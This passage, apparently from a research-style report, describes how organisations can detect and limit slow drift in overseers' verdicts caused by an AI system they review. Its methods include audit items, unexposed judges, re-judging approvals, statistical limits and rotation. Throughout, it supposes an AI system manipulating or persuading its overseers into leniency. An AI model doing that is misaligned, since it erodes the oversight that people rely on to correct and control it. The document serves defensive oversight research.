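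A shift that fades during the break probably depended on continued contact, as the effects of fatigue or short-lived persuasion do. A shift that lasts could come from learning, but also from a misleading argument that the overseer has accepted. The break itself could change verdicts if overseers have lost skills, as the colonoscopy study suggests. The test is much easier with an AI overseer that has long-term memory, because the operator can run copies with and without the memory on the same cases.

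4. Ask whether the shift favours the system under review. The organisation can compare verdicts on that system's requests with verdicts on similar requests from people and other AI systems. The growing harshness on Chatbot Arena affected all models, which suggests a general change in expectations. If overseers had become eight points more lenient towards one system and two points more lenient towards everyone else, the organisation should look closely at that system.

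The difference could still have a good reason, such as a record of reliable work. To separate the effect of the system's reputation from the effect of how it presents its requests, the organisation can show overseers the same request with and without the system's name, and with either the system's own justification or a plain one. A shift that benefits everyone doesn't rule out the system's influence, since overseers may apply an argument they learned from it to all requests.

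5. Have unexposed judges weigh the reasons. The organisation asks overseers to explain verdicts they would once have decided differently. Unexposed judges first decide each case from the original evidence, then read the explanation and decide again. Some explanations should defend the old verdict, so that the judges can't assume the new one is right. An overseer might explain, for example, that the system now runs in an isolated environment where a mistake would be harmless. The judges can check that claim.

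If the judges find an explanation sound, perhaps the organisation should accept the shift. But an explanation may repeat the AI system's own arguments, which could mislead unexposed judges as easily as they misled the overseers. Dai worried about this kind of error, which neither the person nor the person's AI can detect. Judges who have read the explanations have also had some exposure, so they should leave the comparison group.

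The organisation shouldn't rely on overseers' own sense of whether the system manipulated them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people made decisions after talking to a neutral AI agent or a manipulative one. Participants rated both kinds similarly on all three qualities they assessed.

Records of how overseers work can provide more clues. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay constant, and whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes are high. Hasty reviews would point to fatigue or complacency rather than persuasion. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that the measures may become less useful once people are judged by them.

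Zhang and Esposito also recommend comparing ratings with real outcomes. If overseers approve more because the system has become safer, approved requests should cause incidents less often. This may take a long time to confirm when incidents are rare. If one approval in a thousand causes an incident, 3,000 approvals a month will produce about three, and that number will often double or halve by chance.

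If unchanged cases confirm the shift and unexposed judges reject the reasons for it, the organisation should treat the shift as harmful, whatever its cause. If the reasons are sound, the organisation should write the new standard into its policy and update the baseline as described earlier. The other checks help to identify the source of the shift, but none can show that the AI system intended it. Showing intent would require evidence from the system's logs, its reasoning or controlled tests.

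### Verdicts already issued

Restoring the overseers' standard doesn't correct the decisions they have already made. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on interactions between people and robots, notes that brief contact rarely changes behaviour permanently, but that the decisions it shapes can be hard to undo.

Suppose overseers used to approve 30% of requests and now approve 38%. Out of 10,000 requests a month, they now approve 3,800, about 800 of which they would previously have rejected. The monitor doesn't show which 800, so finding them would require re-judging every approval. At 15 minutes a case, that would take 950 hours for each month affected.

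The organisation can start from the monitor's estimate of when the shift began, allowing for an error of a few months. Unexposed judges should first re-judge approvals that still have effects and could do serious harm, such as standing access to production servers. They should also re-judge a random sample of the rest to estimate how many they would reverse. If almost none of the sampled approvals were harmful, re-judging all the others may not be worth the time. When an overseer has become too strict, the organisation should re-examine rejections instead.

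*Moral Change or Noise?* suggests reweighting training data when people's preferences have changed legitimately, and using training methods that tolerate noise when their answers are merely inconsistent. Noise-tolerant methods are poorly suited to influenced verdicts, because the errors in those verdicts don't cancel out as random ones do. It is safer to leave influenced verdicts out of training or replace them with verdicts from unexposed judges. If a model has already learned from influenced verdicts, its developer can train another version without them and compare the two.

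### What two quiet years show

The absence of an alarm from the original monitor is weak evidence against drift. The monitor compares only one month at a time with the baseline, so a constant shift of two points would have about a 62% chance of going undetected for two years. Even if the organisation knew its baseline exactly, two years without an alarm would rule out with 95% confidence only constant shifts above about four points.

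Suppose the organisation initially thought there was a 20% chance that its overseers had shifted by two points and an 80% chance that they hadn't shifted at all. After two years without an alarm, the chance of a shift would still be about 14%.

The same verdicts provide a much tighter limit if the organisation combines them. Two years of monitoring produces 9,600 verdicts. With a baseline of 2,400, the standard error of the average shift is

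45.8 × √(1/2,400 + 1/9,600) = 1.05 points.

The one-sided 95% upper limit is 1.645 standard errors, or about 1.7 points, above the estimated average shift. If the estimate is zero, the data are consistent with an average shift of up to 1.7 points. If the estimate is half a point, the limit is 2.2 points. The organisation should report this limit rather than say it found no influence. At 10,000 requests a month, an average shift of 1.7 points would mean about 4,100 extra approvals over the two years.

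The current shift could be larger than the average. If overseers drifted steadily over the two years, the shift in the final month would be almost twice the average, so an average of 1.7 points would mean a current shift of about 3.3. More monitoring would help only slightly, because the error in a baseline of 2,400 verdicts keeps the upper limit on the average shift at least 1.5 points above the estimate.

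This limit covers only what the audit items measure, and it would be twice as high if overseers recognised half of them.

Two changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. If the overseers were becoming harsher, like the raters on Chatbot Arena, while the AI system made them more lenient, their approval rate might stay at 30%. A comparison group of overseers who weren't exposed to the system could reveal this.

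A period without alarms is also weak evidence of what will happen after the system changes. Zhang and Esposito estimated how quickly an evaluation of their agent went out of date. After about five weeks, the uncertainty in their forecast was as large as the biggest difference they had seen between versions of the agent. That figure is imprecise and is based on a few sudden changes. Still, two years without an alarm from one model provide limited reassurance about a more persuasive replacement.

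### Limits that don't depend on detection

Because a monitor will always miss some influence, an organisation should also limit how much can accumulate. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes "bounded influence", which compares a person's expected preferences after using an AI system with those expected under a baseline, such as teaching by a human tutor. It limits both the difference at each step and the total over a period. The limit on the total is essential for slow influence, because a system that stayed within a limit of half a point a month could still shift overseers by 12 points in two years.

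To enforce these limits directly, the organisation would have to measure the influence, which is the original problem. It can more easily limit the exposure that causes the influence.

Rotation is one way to do this. If overseers work with the AI system for 12 months and then move to other work, influence of half a point a month can shift each of them by at most six points. With staggered start dates, the average shift across the team would be about three points.

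However, newcomers may inherit some of the shift, for example if departing overseers train them or if they use recent verdicts as precedents. If newcomers start with half their predecessors' final shift, the first group ends at 6 points, the second at 9, the third at 10.5, and later groups approach 12. When newcomers inherit a share h, the final shift tends to 6/(1 − h):

| Share of the shift that newcomers inherit | Shift that later overseers approach by the end of their tenure |
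|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| 25% | 8 points |
| 50% | 12 points |
| 75% | 24 points |
| All | No limit short of the end of the scale |

Good handovers therefore matter as much as short tenures. The organisation can train newcomers with the sealed baseline cases and a written policy, and keep departing overseers out of the training. For an AI overseer with long-term memory, the equivalent is to clear the memory after a fixed number of cases and carry over no summary that the old memory helped produce.

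Rotation works less well if influence acts quickly. If overseers shift by six points in their first month and then stop, replacing them every year makes almost no difference. Replacing overseers too often also wastes their experience; the raters in Jain and colleagues' study became considerably more accurate between waves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would preserve more of their expertise than moving them to different work.

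The organisation can also limit how much time each overseer spends with the system during their tenure. If influence is proportional to that time, halving it reduces the shift over 12 months from six points to three. Restricting the kind of exposure may have fewer drawbacks. In the second wave of Jain and colleagues' study, showing raters search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on difficult sentences that the AI fact-checker had judged correctly, without significantly affecting their accuracy where it was wrong. Raters who also saw its reasoning and conclusions did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. The organisation might therefore show overseers the evidence for a request before, or instead of, the AI system's argument. If the system chooses the evidence, it could still influence them by leaving things out.

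Strictly limiting what overseers see can make them worse at their job. Christiano proposed restricting an overseer to small, simple inputs to reduce the risk of manipulation. Dai objected that an overseer who sees a task only in small pieces may lose the context needed to understand what the user wants. For example, a reviewer who sees one line of a code change is safe from a long misleading argument but can't tell whether the whole change is dangerous.

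Unaided practice helps overseers keep the skills they need to disagree with the system. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI help. They also suggest that overseers record their own view before seeing the AI system's recommendation. If overseers recorded a first verdict on 1,000 requests a month and changed it on 10% of them, the organisation could estimate the recommendations' immediate effect on the approval rate with a standard error of about one percentage point. It would still need audit items to measure lasting changes, since the first verdict may already reflect months of exposure to the system.

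Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks and rotation remain effective as judgment deteriorates, because they don't depend on overseers noticing a problem. This is a good reason to use them alongside a monitor, but the researchers haven't tested whether breaks and rotation prevent standards from drifting. To find out whether they work, an organisation that introduces them should keep its audit items running and, if possible, stagger the start across randomly chosen teams.
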